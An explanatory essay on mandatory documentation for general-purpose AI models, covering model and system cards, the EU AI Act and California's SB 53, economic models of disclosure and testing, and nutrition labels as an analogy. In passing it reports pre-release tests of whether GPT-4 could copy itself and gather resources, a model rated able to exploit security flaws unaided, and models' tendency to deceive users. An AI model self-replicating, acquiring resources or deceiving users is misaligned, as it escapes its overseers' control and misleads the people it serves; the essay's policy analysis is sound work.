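# Mandatory documentation for general-purpose AI models and its effect on testing

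## Model cards, system cards and the duties attached to them

Developers of large AI models publish documents that describe what a model is for, how it performed in tests and what can go wrong with it. The best known are the model card, a short structured summary, and the system card, a longer report that usually appears on the day of release. Until recently developers decided whether to write such documents and what to put in them. The European Union's AI Act has required developers to document their general-purpose models since August 2025, and since January 2026 California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new one.

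A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, contrasts it in *General-purpose AI models* with a model that does one narrow job, such as spotting faulty components on a production line. Because "a wide range" is hard to measure, lawmakers also look at the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicative threshold for a general-purpose model of 10²³ FLOP, together with an ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that could spread widely through the EU market. SB 53 applies to "frontier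 models", which start ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

### From training to release

A developer does not know in advance exactly what abilities training will give a model. It finds out through pre-release testing, which examines the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards before outsiders can use it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, describes this process for one model.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside specialists, eventually more than 50, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and law. They did red teaming, "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in which testers think like attackers. OpenAI also built automatic tests. It gave the model prompts designed to draw out hate speech or advice on self-harm and crime, then used software and human reviewers to estimate how often the answers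 contained such material. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit acting as an external evaluator, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not.

Drawing on these findings, OpenAI trained the model to refuse certain requests and added classifiers, smaller programs that flag forbidden content, to its monitoring. It then tested again, with a last round of internal attacks on the launch version on March 10, 2023, the month of the launch. OpenAI conceded that its choice of testers was biased, since most had ties to English-speaking, Western countries and their concerns were probably those already common in universities and AI companies.

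The release decision comes at the end of this process and has more than two possible outcomes. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model. The rating comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, an example of a frontier AI framework, which is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. That same month, Anthropic made separate release decisions for two forms of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the form for general use has extra safeguards that block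 certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A developer may also deploy a model internally, for its own staff only, before release or instead of it.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

This kind of documentation began with datasets. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where manufacturers supply even the simplest component with a sheet on its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They wrote questions for dataset makers in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. One of their worked examples covers Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs for research on face recognition. It gives the dataset's size as 13,233 images of 5,749 people and has "Unknown" as the entry for ethical review.

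Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to read the questions before collecting any data, so that the questions could change the work as well as help document it. When they gave the list to product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics that were grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones. They warned that a datasheet could expose its owner to legal risk. These are informal observations, not experimental results, but they are an early sign that people who must answer questions about their own product avoid the awkward ones.

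Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, carried the idea over to trained models. Their model card runs to one or two pages under nine headings:

- Model Details
- Intended Use
- Factors
- Metrics
- Evaluation Data
- Training Data
- Quantitative Analyses
- Ethical Considerations
- Caveats and Recommendations

In a model card, "factors" are the groups of people, equipment and surroundings across which a model's performance may vary. The format's main requirement is that developers break down test results by these factors, because a good average can hide a high error rate for one group, such as older men.

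Besides electronics datasheets, Mitchell and colleagues cited as precedents TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for prediction models in medicine, and a 1998 mandate from the US Food and Drug Administration to break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender. They also cited car crash tests, in which engineers introduced dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the model card's entry on unsuitable uses.

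Some of these precedents rest on standardized tests, which AI lacked. Gebru and colleagues explain that an electronics datasheet reports the results of tests set by international standards. Mitchell and colleagues found that machine learning had neither standard stress tests nor a standard format for reporting them. The model card supplied a format, but developers still chose which tests to run.

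"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its Intended Use section lists the program as "Not suitable for emotion detection", because the people who labelled the training pictures had judged only what faces looked like. The Factors section lists race and skin type as possibly relevant, but the results cover only gender and age because the test photographs had no labels for the rest. Readers can therefore see that the program was not tested by race or skin type, which is useful to know and takes the developer very little effort to report.

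A second sample card covers a program that scores online comments for "toxicity". Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and some users had noticed. By the fifth version the developers had evened out the scores. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that routinely writing model cards might help such teams find these faults earlier. This was a conjecture, because they did not compare teams that wrote cards with teams that did not. They also acknowledged that a card's value depends on its author's integrity, and doubted that any standard could soon rule out misleading cards.

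System cards describe what a whole system does, which a card for each model leaves out. A product such as Instagram's ranking of posts combines several models with other software, and the same image classifier may help to remove harmful posts in one place and recommend posts in another. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* introduced a prototype for that ranking system in February 2022. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) sets out the underlying proposal, an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use data.

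OpenAI adopted the name "system card" for GPT-4 a year later. Meta had written for curious users of an app, but OpenAI focused on dangers, tests and safeguards, and counted usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system. In a typical entry, OpenAI reports that the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model in an internal evaluation of avoiding "open-domain hallucinations", which are confident false statements about the world.

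System cards are now much longer than the original two-page model card. The one for Claude Fable 5, published in June 2026, has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Developers also revise them after publication. Two days after that card came out, Anthropic corrected several figure labels and the setting at which the model had done best on one test, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). OpenAI made a more substantial change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release, when it expanded on the limits of its alignment tests and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

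Developers name these documents inconsistently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards, while Google prefers model cards and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" with similar contents, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025). The contents vary just as much as the names, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration complained in *AI System Disclosures* (2024).

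### Four duties

In public debate, people often use "transparency" for four separate duties that a law can impose on a developer: testing a model, keeping records about it, reporting to a regulator or customer, and publishing information. The AI Act and SB 53 contain examples of each.

A duty to test requires the developer to carry out specified tests, regardless of who sees the results. The AI Act imposes this duty on providers of models with systemic risk. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* text, they must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and conduct and document adversarial testing, the Act's term for red teaming. The Act does not require them to publish the results, and authorities that obtain the information must keep it confidential.

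The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires providers of general-purpose models to keep an up-to-date technical file that includes the testing process and evaluation results. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from this duty if their models carry no systemic risk. The article does not itself list tests that a provider must run.

In the EU, a model's provider must give its technical file on request to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission. It must also give downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Many developers meet these duties by signing the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of detailed measures. Signatories document each model in a template called the Model Documentation Form and send the AI Office a safety and security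 Model Report on their most capable models. In California, large developers must by default send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

The two laws differ most over publication. Article 53 requires a provider to publish a summary of the content it used for training, but not its test results. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when or before they deploy a new frontier model (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A system card or model card counts as the report if it has the required contents.

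The four duties differ widely. Suppose, for example, that a month before launch a developer tests its new model with 300 requests for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the model gives usable help 18 times (6 percent).

| Duty | What the developer must do with the 6 percent | What happens if it never runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| To test | Nothing further, if it used the required method | It breaks the law |
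| To keep records | File the figure, the method and the date | The file has no entry |
| To report | Give the figure to the regulator, or tell customers about the weakness | It has no figure to report |
| To publish | Release the figure or a summary, less any redactions the law allows | It has no figure to publish |

A duty to disclose, whether to the public, a regulator or customers, covers only what the developer knows, so a developer that skips a test has no result to disclose. SB 53 partly closes this gap. It requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it, which makes any test promised there binding even if the statute does not name it. A developer that has not promised a test may lawfully skip it, but may not pretend to have run it, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

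The effect of disclosure laws on safety depends on whether developers respond by testing more, less, differently or at other times. Customers and journalists compare published results, so a developer may run extra tests to protect its reputation. Liability may also affect testing, because a documented result can later serve as evidence of what the company knew. A written commitment can bind a developer to tests that it might otherwise drop as a launch date approaches. But a developer that must disclose whatever it finds may choose not to look for bad news, a possibility that economists have modelled formally. If the report is due on launch day, the developer may also cut tests short or move them to meet the date.

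## How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

In early economic work on disclosure, Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that sellers often need no legal duty to disclose. In his example, a merchant sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box has room for at most 100 apples, they know that the merchant has counted them, and he cannot lie on the label. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers can infer that the box holds exactly six, because with seven the merchant would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they can infer that an unlabelled box is empty. The merchant therefore does best to state the true number, even when it is low.

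In what economists call "unraveling", the best seller discloses its quality to stand out, which lowers the average quality of the sellers that stay silent. The next best then gains by disclosing too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. If markets worked this way, a law that required disclosure would give buyers no new information.

In practice many sellers stay silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of this research by Dranove and Jin (2010), notes that restaurants have not usually displayed their hygiene reports until regulators made them. It lists the assumptions that unraveling requires, including that disclosure is free, that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, and that sellers have complete information about their own products. A seller that must run tests to learn about its product does not meet the last assumption.

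In *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, Golding (1982) models what firms disclose when some tests are inconclusive. Buyers cannot tell a firm with no result from a firm with a bad one, and a firm with a bad result can claim it never ran the test. Firms therefore publish results above a certain quality and hide the rest. The model assumes that quality is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum. Even if only 1 percent of tests are inconclusive, firms with results hide the worst 9 percent of them. If 25 percent are inconclusive, they hide the worst third.

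### Polinsky and Shavell's model

Chance determines which firms are ignorant in that version of Golding's model, whereas Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, let firms choose whether to test. Each firm in their model is the only seller of its product and does not initially know *h*, the average harm the product causes a buyer. It can find out by paying a testing cost *k*, which differs from firm to firm. Buyers know how harm varies across products, but they cannot see a firm's *h*, its *k* or whether it has tested. A buyer purchases if the product is worth at least its price plus the harm the buyer expects. The firm sets the most profitable price, and π(*h*) is its profit when buyers expect harm *h*. Firms are not liable for harm in the basic version.

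Suppose first that disclosure is mandatory. A firm that tests must publish *h*, and it earns π(*h*). A firm that has not tested has nothing to publish. Buyers know that silence can only mean ignorance, so they expect the average harm, E(*h*), and the firm earns π(E(*h*)). Before it knows the result, a test is worth this much to the firm:

E[π(*h*)] − π(E(*h*))

This value is positive because a firm that knows its product's harm can choose a better price. The firm tests when *k* does not exceed this value.

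When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that finds low harm publishes it and a firm that finds high harm keeps quiet. Buyers realize that the silent firms include some with bad results, so they expect more than the average harm from all of them. Polinsky and Shavell write this expectation as E(*h*|N), where N stands for nondisclosure. A firm with a bad result earns π(E(*h*|N)), exactly what it would have earned without testing. A test is therefore worth the average gain from good news, with bad news counted as zero:

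E[max(π(*h*) − π(E(*h*|N)), 0)]

A test is always worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure. When disclosure is voluntary, the firm can withhold a bad result, and a firm that skips the test does worse because buyers suspect it of hiding something, so more firms test. The number of firms that test and buyers' suspicion of silent firms depend on each other, so they have to be calculated together.

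Polinsky and Shavell then compare social welfare, which they define as the value buyers get from products minus harm, production costs and testing costs. Mandatory disclosure lets buyers see bad results, and they do not suspect firms that have no results of hiding bad ones. Under voluntary disclosure, more firms discover good results and publish them. In one example, a product causes harm of 4 or 6, and half of the firms can test cheaply. When 80 percent of products have the lower harm, those firms test under both rules, and welfare is higher with mandatory disclosure (0.79 against 0.70). When only 25 percent have the lower harm, no firm tests under mandatory disclosure, and welfare is slightly higher with voluntary disclosure (0.163 against 0.150). Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which rule gives higher welfare.

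### An example with two outcomes

In a simpler case, buyers' values for a product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, production is free, and harm is either 0 or 0.4 with equal chance. If buyers expect harm *h*, the best price is (1 − *h*)/2 and profit is (1 − *h*)²/4. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 0.25 if its product is harmless and 0.09 if it is harmful, an average of 0.17 before the cost of testing. A firm that does not test earns 0.16, because buyers expect harm of 0.2. A test is therefore worth 0.01, and if testing costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, 5 percent of firms test.

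Under voluntary disclosure, buyers expect harm of about 0.229 from a firm that discloses nothing, and such a firm earns about 0.149. A test has an even chance of raising its earnings to 0.25, so the test is worth about 0.051, and about 25 percent of firms test. The table gives the approximate results for 1,000 firms.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that test | 50 | 254 |
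| Harmless products, result published | 25 | 127 |
| Harmful products, result published | 25 | 0 |
| Harmful products, result hidden | 0 | 127 |
| Firms that do not test | 950 | 746 |
| Harm that buyers expect from a silent firm | 0.2 | 0.229 |

Buyers learn the truth about 50 products under mandatory disclosure, half of them harmful, and about 127 under voluntary disclosure, all harmless. Under voluntary disclosure, another 127 firms know that their products are harmful and sell them alongside untested products.

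In this model, more testing can reduce welfare. If products sold at cost, knowing a product's harm would be worth 0.02 to society, so 10 percent of firms should ideally test. Mandatory disclosure produces half that much testing, consistent with Polinsky and Shavell's proof that a firm facing straight-line demand captures half the social value of a test. Under voluntary disclosure, firms do two and a half times the ideal amount of testing. Total welfare is about 0.241 under mandatory disclosure and 0.236 under voluntary disclosure, because the extra tests cost more than they add through better purchases. Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, also found that a party with all the bargaining power often gathers more information than is worthwhile when it can choose what to disclose.

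The model firmly predicts that testing will fall, but whether this matters depends on what the lost tests would have been useful for. In the model, their only use is to help buyers decide what to buy.

### Matthews and Postlewaite's paradox

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, had already reached a starker result: sellers test and disclose voluntarily, and stop only if the law makes disclosure mandatory. The crucial difference from Polinsky and Shavell's model is that testing is free, as Polinsky and Shavell (2006) explain in the working-paper version of their article. When disclosure is voluntary, a silent seller therefore cannot plausibly claim ignorance. Buyers assume the worst, which drives the seller to test and publish everything, as in Grossman's market. Under a duty to disclose, buyers can infer that a law-abiding seller that says nothing knows nothing,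 so it can leave its product untested without arousing suspicion.

The paradox arises only if testing is free and the seller's profit would not rise, on average, from knowing the result. In the two-outcome example, a firm with no testing costs would gain 0.01 from testing even under mandatory disclosure, so it would test under either rule.

Under voluntary disclosure, buyers learn everything in Matthews and Postlewaite's model, but not in Polinsky and Shavell's. There, testing is costly, so some firms have a real reason not to test, and firms with bad results can stay silent and pass for them. Shavell's earlier model, from 1994, also had costly tests, yet mandatory disclosure was always better than voluntary disclosure. Sellers in that model could charge buyers the full value of the product, so they already had the right incentive to test.

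### Changing the assumptions

If every firm must test, buyers know that a silent firm has results it chose not to publish. Sceptical buyers would expect harm of 0.4 from any silent firm in the example, so firms with better results would publish them even without a duty to do so. Polinsky and Shavell accept that disclosure should be mandatory if a government can control testing perfectly, but they doubt that it can, because regulators know too little about which tests are worth running. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame but not the toxicity of the smoke.

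A testing duty can also be expensive. The average test in the example costs 0.1, while full information improves purchases by only 0.015 per firm. Golding adds that firms that must test have a reason to make better products, a benefit this comparison leaves out. In his model, mandatory testing raises welfare if that improvement is worth the cost of the tests and lowers it otherwise. Drug laws, chemical laws and the EU's rules for the most capable AI models require both testing and reporting.

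A firm under strict liability pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they don't care about *h*, and it makes no difference whether the firm must disclose it. The firm still wants to know its own costs. In the example, it would charge 0.5 for a harmless product, 0.7 for a harmful one and 0.6 for an untested one, and a test is worth 0.01 whether or not disclosure is mandatory. Strict liability therefore keeps a duty to disclose from changing the amount of testing, but testing stays at the lower level that such a duty would otherwise produce. Under a negligence rule, where firms pay only if they took too little care, Polinsky and Shavell's firms take enough care to avoid liability, so the original results hold.

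Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model start out equally ignorant of their products' risks. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms had some knowledge of their own risks, buyers would think worse of those that chose not to test, though either disclosure rule could still be better overall. Suppose the original example is changed so that half the firms know their product has a 25 percent chance of being harmful and the other half know theirs has a 75 percent chance, while buyers cannot tell them apart. Under mandatory disclosure, about 28 percent of the safer group test, but none of the riskier group do, even though their products most need testing. Under voluntary disclosure, about 40 percent of the safer group and 13 percent of the riskier group test. Total testing under the mandatory rule is still higher than in the original example.

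The model relies on buyers to treat silence with the right amount of suspicion, but they may be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when information was withheld, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average and influenced how much they withheld.

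Voluntary disclosure is a less attractive policy when buyers are trusting. If buyers in the example assumed that every silent firm was average, about 22 percent of firms would test, slightly fewer than before, because buyers would no longer penalise firms for skipping the test. Harmful products would sell at too high a price. A duty to disclose would still cut testing to 5 percent, but it would also end this deception, which sceptical buyers partly see through on their own.

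**A choice of tests.** The analysis so far assumes a single test that reveals the whole truth. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), the seller privately chooses one of several tests. Buyers learn which test was taken only if the seller publishes the result. Any test may also fail to give a usable result, so a seller's silence could always mean that it has nothing to publish.

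The paper shows that the seller picks the test that would bring the lowest price if buyers knew which test it had taken and it published no result. Suppose buyers expect test A, but staying silent after test B would justify a lower price. The seller could secretly take B and publish a good result. If the result was bad, it could stay silent and still get the higher price, because buyers would assume it had taken A. Buyers can avoid this only if they already expect the test for which silence justifies the lowest price.

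This has the benefit of favouring accurate tests that rarely fail to give a result. But the seller gains only by separating its product from those of silent sellers, so it has no use for finer grades above that line. If a simple pass/fail test is cheaper, the seller will use one and make it too easy. In Golding's case, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a quarter of tests inconclusive, the seller sets the pass mark at 0.33. A mark of about 0.58 would bring prices as close as possible to true quality (measured by the squared gap between them). A regulator can therefore improve the information in the market by setting a minimum standard. When tests are costly, a higher standard also means that fewer sellers pay for one. As an exception to easy tests, DeMarzo and colleagues found that sellers who privately know their product is good may choose harder ones to prove it.

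### How well the model fits AI developers

AI developers have wide discretion over how difficult a risk test is and what score counts as passing. A disclosure law that leaves these choices to developers encourages easy tests as well as fewer tests. Developers can also often guess which tests will go badly, because they have seen how earlier models behaved and have used the new one themselves.

Outsiders can tell whether a developer has tested its model more easily for some tests than for others. If every rival publishes a score on a well-known coding benchmark, customers will notice a missing score and assume it was poor, so unraveling may work there without any law. But few customers know which tests exist for whether a model can help with biological weapons, let alone which ones a developer ran.

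To enforce the duty, the state also has to find out about results that a developer would like to hide. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can discover whether a firm has a result, since it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. In the model in *The enforcement of mandatory disclosure rules* (2018), stricter monitoring leads firms to report less selectively, but also to look for less information.

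Polinsky and Shavell's model assumes that buyers pay less for a dangerous product because they expect to be hurt by it, which fits AI badly. If an AI model helped someone carry out a large cyberattack, most of the victims would not be its customers. The test result would then barely affect sales, and the value of testing in Polinsky and Shavell's formulas would shrink towards zero under both rules. The developer's incentives would come from regulators, courts and its reputation. A duty to report could still discourage testing through these channels, because a bad result might delay a launch or become evidence in a lawsuit, while a good one would bring in few extra customers.

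Developers also test for reasons unrelated to disclosure: to avoid scandals, abuse of their services and damage to their own systems. If these benefits were worth 0.05 to each firm in the example, 30 percent of firms would test under mandatory disclosure instead of 5 percent. If they were worth 0.19, all firms would test.

The most important omission from Polinsky and Shavell's model is repair. The model treats harm as fixed, whereas OpenAI used its test results to train GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a firm in the example can make a harmful product harmless for 0.05. After a bad result, it earns 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 by repairing the product and disclosing that it is now harmless, which is more than the 0.16 it would earn by staying silent. A test is then worth 0.065, and about 32 percent of firms test, whether or not disclosure is mandatory. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure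 lead to the same amount of testing as long as a repair costs less than 0.09.

A duty to disclose should do little to discourage tests for faults that developers can easily fix before launch, such as a model's willingness to answer a particular kind of dangerous question. It is more likely to discourage tests for faults that are hard to fix or that nobody yet knows how to fix, such as a tendency to deceive users. A developer that fears such a result can postpone the test until the model is on sale and the launch report has been published.

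## Food labels as a model for AI documentation

Advocates of standard documentation for AI often cite the Nutrition Facts panel on American food as the example to follow. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm can avoid disclosure by not testing, because it then has nothing to publish. Federal law, however, prohibits food labels that omit the amounts of certain nutrients, according to *Food Labeling* (2008), a Government Accountability Office report. A biscuit maker therefore cannot leave the line for fat blank on the grounds that it never measured the fat.

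### How the nutrition label works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its first nutrition labelling rules in 1973, for foods with added nutrients or a nutrition claim. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 extended labelling to nearly all foods the FDA regulates, and most have had to carry a nutrition panel since 1994. The panel lists calories, fat, cholesterol, carbohydrates, fibre, protein and other nutrients in a set format.

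All the figures refer to one serving. The regulation, published in the eCFR, defines a serving as the amount that people aged four or over usually eat on one occasion. It sets a reference amount for each type of food, so a maker cannot make a fatty food look low in fat by choosing a tiny serving. It also gives rules for converting the reference amount into household units, and defines a cup as 240 millilitres and a teaspoon as 5 millilitres. If the reference amount for muffins were 100 grams, an 80-gram muffin would count as one serving, and so would three 30-gram muffins.

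Food makers are responsible for the nutrition figures on their labels. FDA's *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998) recommends laboratory analysis by the official methods of AOAC International, an association of analytical chemists, but lets companies get the figures in other ways, such as calculating them from a recipe's ingredients. Companies therefore must disclose the figures but don't have to run any particular test. They still have a reason to get the figures right, because FDA can analyse the food.

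To check a label, FDA takes 12 packages from one production lot, each from a different, randomly chosen shipping case. It mixes them into a single sample and compares the laboratory result with the label. The permitted error depends on the nutrient:

- Vitamins, minerals and similar nutrients that the maker has added must reach at least 100 percent of the stated amount.
- The same nutrients must reach at least 80 percent if they occur naturally in the food.
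- Calories, sugars, fat, cholesterol and sodium must not exceed 120 percent.

If a food's label states 6 grams of fat and a laboratory measures 8 grams, the food contains 133 percent of the stated amount, so its label breaks the rule. FDA usually accepts reasonable errors in the other direction, such as less fat than stated.

FDA does not often make such checks. GAO's *Nutrition Labeling* (1994) warned that regulators would verify relatively few labels in a laboratory, and that visual reviews could not establish whether the numbers were right. GAO later reported that from 2001 to 2007 the number of domestic food firms under FDA's jurisdiction rose from about 51,000 to more than 65,000, while the number inspected fell from 14,721 to 14,566. FDA had no reliable count of the labels its inspectors had read. A GAO official quoted in Baking Business' *Gaps remain in F.D.A. food safety oversight*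 said the agency had not sampled labels at random since 1996.

The labels did well in the random checks that FDA did carry out. In 1994 it analysed 300 foods from grocery shelves and found 87 percent of the nutrient figures accurate, including 94 percent of those for fat and 93 percent of those for calories, according to Deseret News' *Most food labels are accurate* (1994). Two years later it ran more than 2,000 laboratory tests on another 300 samples and found 91 percent of the figures accurate overall. The Department of Health and Human Services (1996), FDA's parent department, presented this as proof that consumers could trust the label. But only 54 percent of the vitamin A figures were accurate, which the department attributed partly to the difficulty of developing a standard method for measuring the vitamin.

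### Effects on buyers and on food makers

The switch from voluntary to mandatory labels let economists test the theory of unraveling on real products. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) combined the labels of salad dressings with supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. While labelling was voluntary, every low-fat dressing had a nutrition label and most of the fattier ones did not. The theory predicts this for the best products, but unraveling went no further. The unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content, so shoppers could not tell which were worst. After labels became mandatory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

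A before-and-after study of one product cannot rule out every other cause, such as a change in tastes. But if shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings, the new labels should not have hurt sales of the fattiest ones. Like the laboratory game run by Jin and colleagues, the result suggests that buyers are not suspicious enough when sellers withhold information.

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* pooled 60 studies from 11 countries, covering voluntary and mandatory labels. Labelling reduced energy intake by 6.6 percent and fat intake by 10.6 percent. It raised vegetable consumption by 13.5 percent, though that figure rests on only five comparisons and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 24.6 percent.

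The same meta-analysis separately examined what manufacturers put into their products. Labelling cut artificial trans fat by 64.3 percent (interval 37.5 to 91.1, three results) and sodium by 8.9 percent (interval 0.6 to 17.3, four results). With so few results, the size of the trans fat effect is very uncertain, but its direction is not in much doubt. *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children* reports that manufacturers substantially reformulated packaged foods to reduce or remove trans fat after the United States began requiring labels to list it on January 1, 2006. Publicity about the dangers of trans fat probably contributed, and three results are too few to separate its effect from the label's.

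*Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, a US Department of Agriculture article by Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff, suggested that mandatory labels may at first change what manufacturers make more than what consumers choose. A manufacturer that expects to report an embarrassing number can change the recipe before anyone sees the number, which also benefits shoppers who never look at labels. Manufacturers could replace trans fat with other fats, so, like the firm in the earlier example that could repair its product, they had less to fear from measuring it.

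The design of a label may also matter. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* reviewed 26 articles on whether labels on the front of a package led food makers to reformulate their products. The two studies of labels that gave figures without a judgement found no effect. All but one of the articles on labels that interpreted the figures, for instance with traffic-light colours, found some effect. Two studies are weak evidence against plain numbers, especially since the American trans fat line is also a plain number.

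### Proposals for an AI label

The best-known proposal to give AI models a short consumer label is Perault's *AI Model Facts*, which sets out the position of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups. The proposal would require developers of base models to publish a brief fact sheet with each new model and correct it when they learn of an important change. Companies that adapt someone else's model would not have to report facts about its training that they may not know.

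Perault also mentions an "AI nutrition label" from the software company Twilio. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) already requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, and the EU requires a similar summary. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists what AB 2013 covers and places it in a line of proposals inspired by food labels. One of these, the 2018 "Dataset Nutrition Label", was meant to expose incomplete or biased training data.

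| Label or law | Fields | Results of safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI Model Facts | Date at which the model's knowledge ends, release date, languages, location of headquarters, links to terms of service, possibly scores on standard benchmarks | None |
| Twilio's label, as Perault describes it | Description of the model, type of model, several "ingredient" categories | None mentioned |
| AB 2013 | Sources and approximate size of the datasets, personal and copyrighted material, licences, synthetic data, processing | None |

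A developer could fill in nearly every line of these forms without testing whether its model is dangerous. AI Model Facts might not even include ordinary performance scores. Perault would consider requiring them where a benchmark is so well established and accessible that reporting it is neither controversial nor too burdensome for a start-up.

He gives two reasons for keeping the sheet so short. The first is cost. Mandatory disclosure carries penalties for mistakes, and a large company has a big legal department to help avoid them, while a start-up may not have a lawyer. If each state wrote its own rules, start-ups would fall further behind and the market would become more concentrated.

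Food labelling gives this argument some support. *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies*, a study of the American label law, reports that large firms had an advantage in responding to it. The researchers put the cost of changing about 250,000 labels at $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion, or roughly $5,600 to $9,200 per label, according to Progressive Grocer's *Study: Nutrition Labels Can Hurt Food Industry Competition*. That cost hurts a small company more than a large one. But products from small makers are not necessarily better documented. Bonnie Liebman of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, told reporters in 1994 that shoppers still could not trust claims on food from local bakeries and delis.

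The cost argument also applies to some AI laws much more than others. Few start-ups come near SB 53's thresholds for training computation and revenue. The exemptions from AB 2013 that Shen and colleagues describe depend on what a system does, such as operating aircraft, not on its developer's size.

Perault's other reason is constitutional. American courts readily accept compelled commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. He points to two Ninth Circuit decisions, *NetChoice v. Bonta* and *X Corp. v. Bonta*, against California laws that made online companies assess risks to children or report on their moderation policies. He argues that a duty to speculate about a model's future dangers would fail for the same reasons. This objection is weaker against a duty to report the result of a completed test, because that result is a fact about the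 past. A safety test could qualify for the fact sheet under Perault's standard if it were as well established as a popular coding benchmark.

### Three gaps in disclosure policy

Shen and colleagues argue that AI data disclosure has taken on the weaknesses of food labels as well as their appeal. They describe three "fallacies", each a gap between what policymakers promise and what disclosure delivers. They write about training data, but much of their argument also applies to safety tests.

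Laws often don't require the information needed to achieve their purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on their personal data learns little from a statement that the datasets include personal information. They would need to submit a document and find out whether it was in the training data, but Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires such access.

If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. A label with benchmark scores would therefore mislead readers unless the developer also reported any overlap between training and test data. Outsiders have trouble detecting this overlap, partly because models can reproduce, word for word, passages that were not in their training data.

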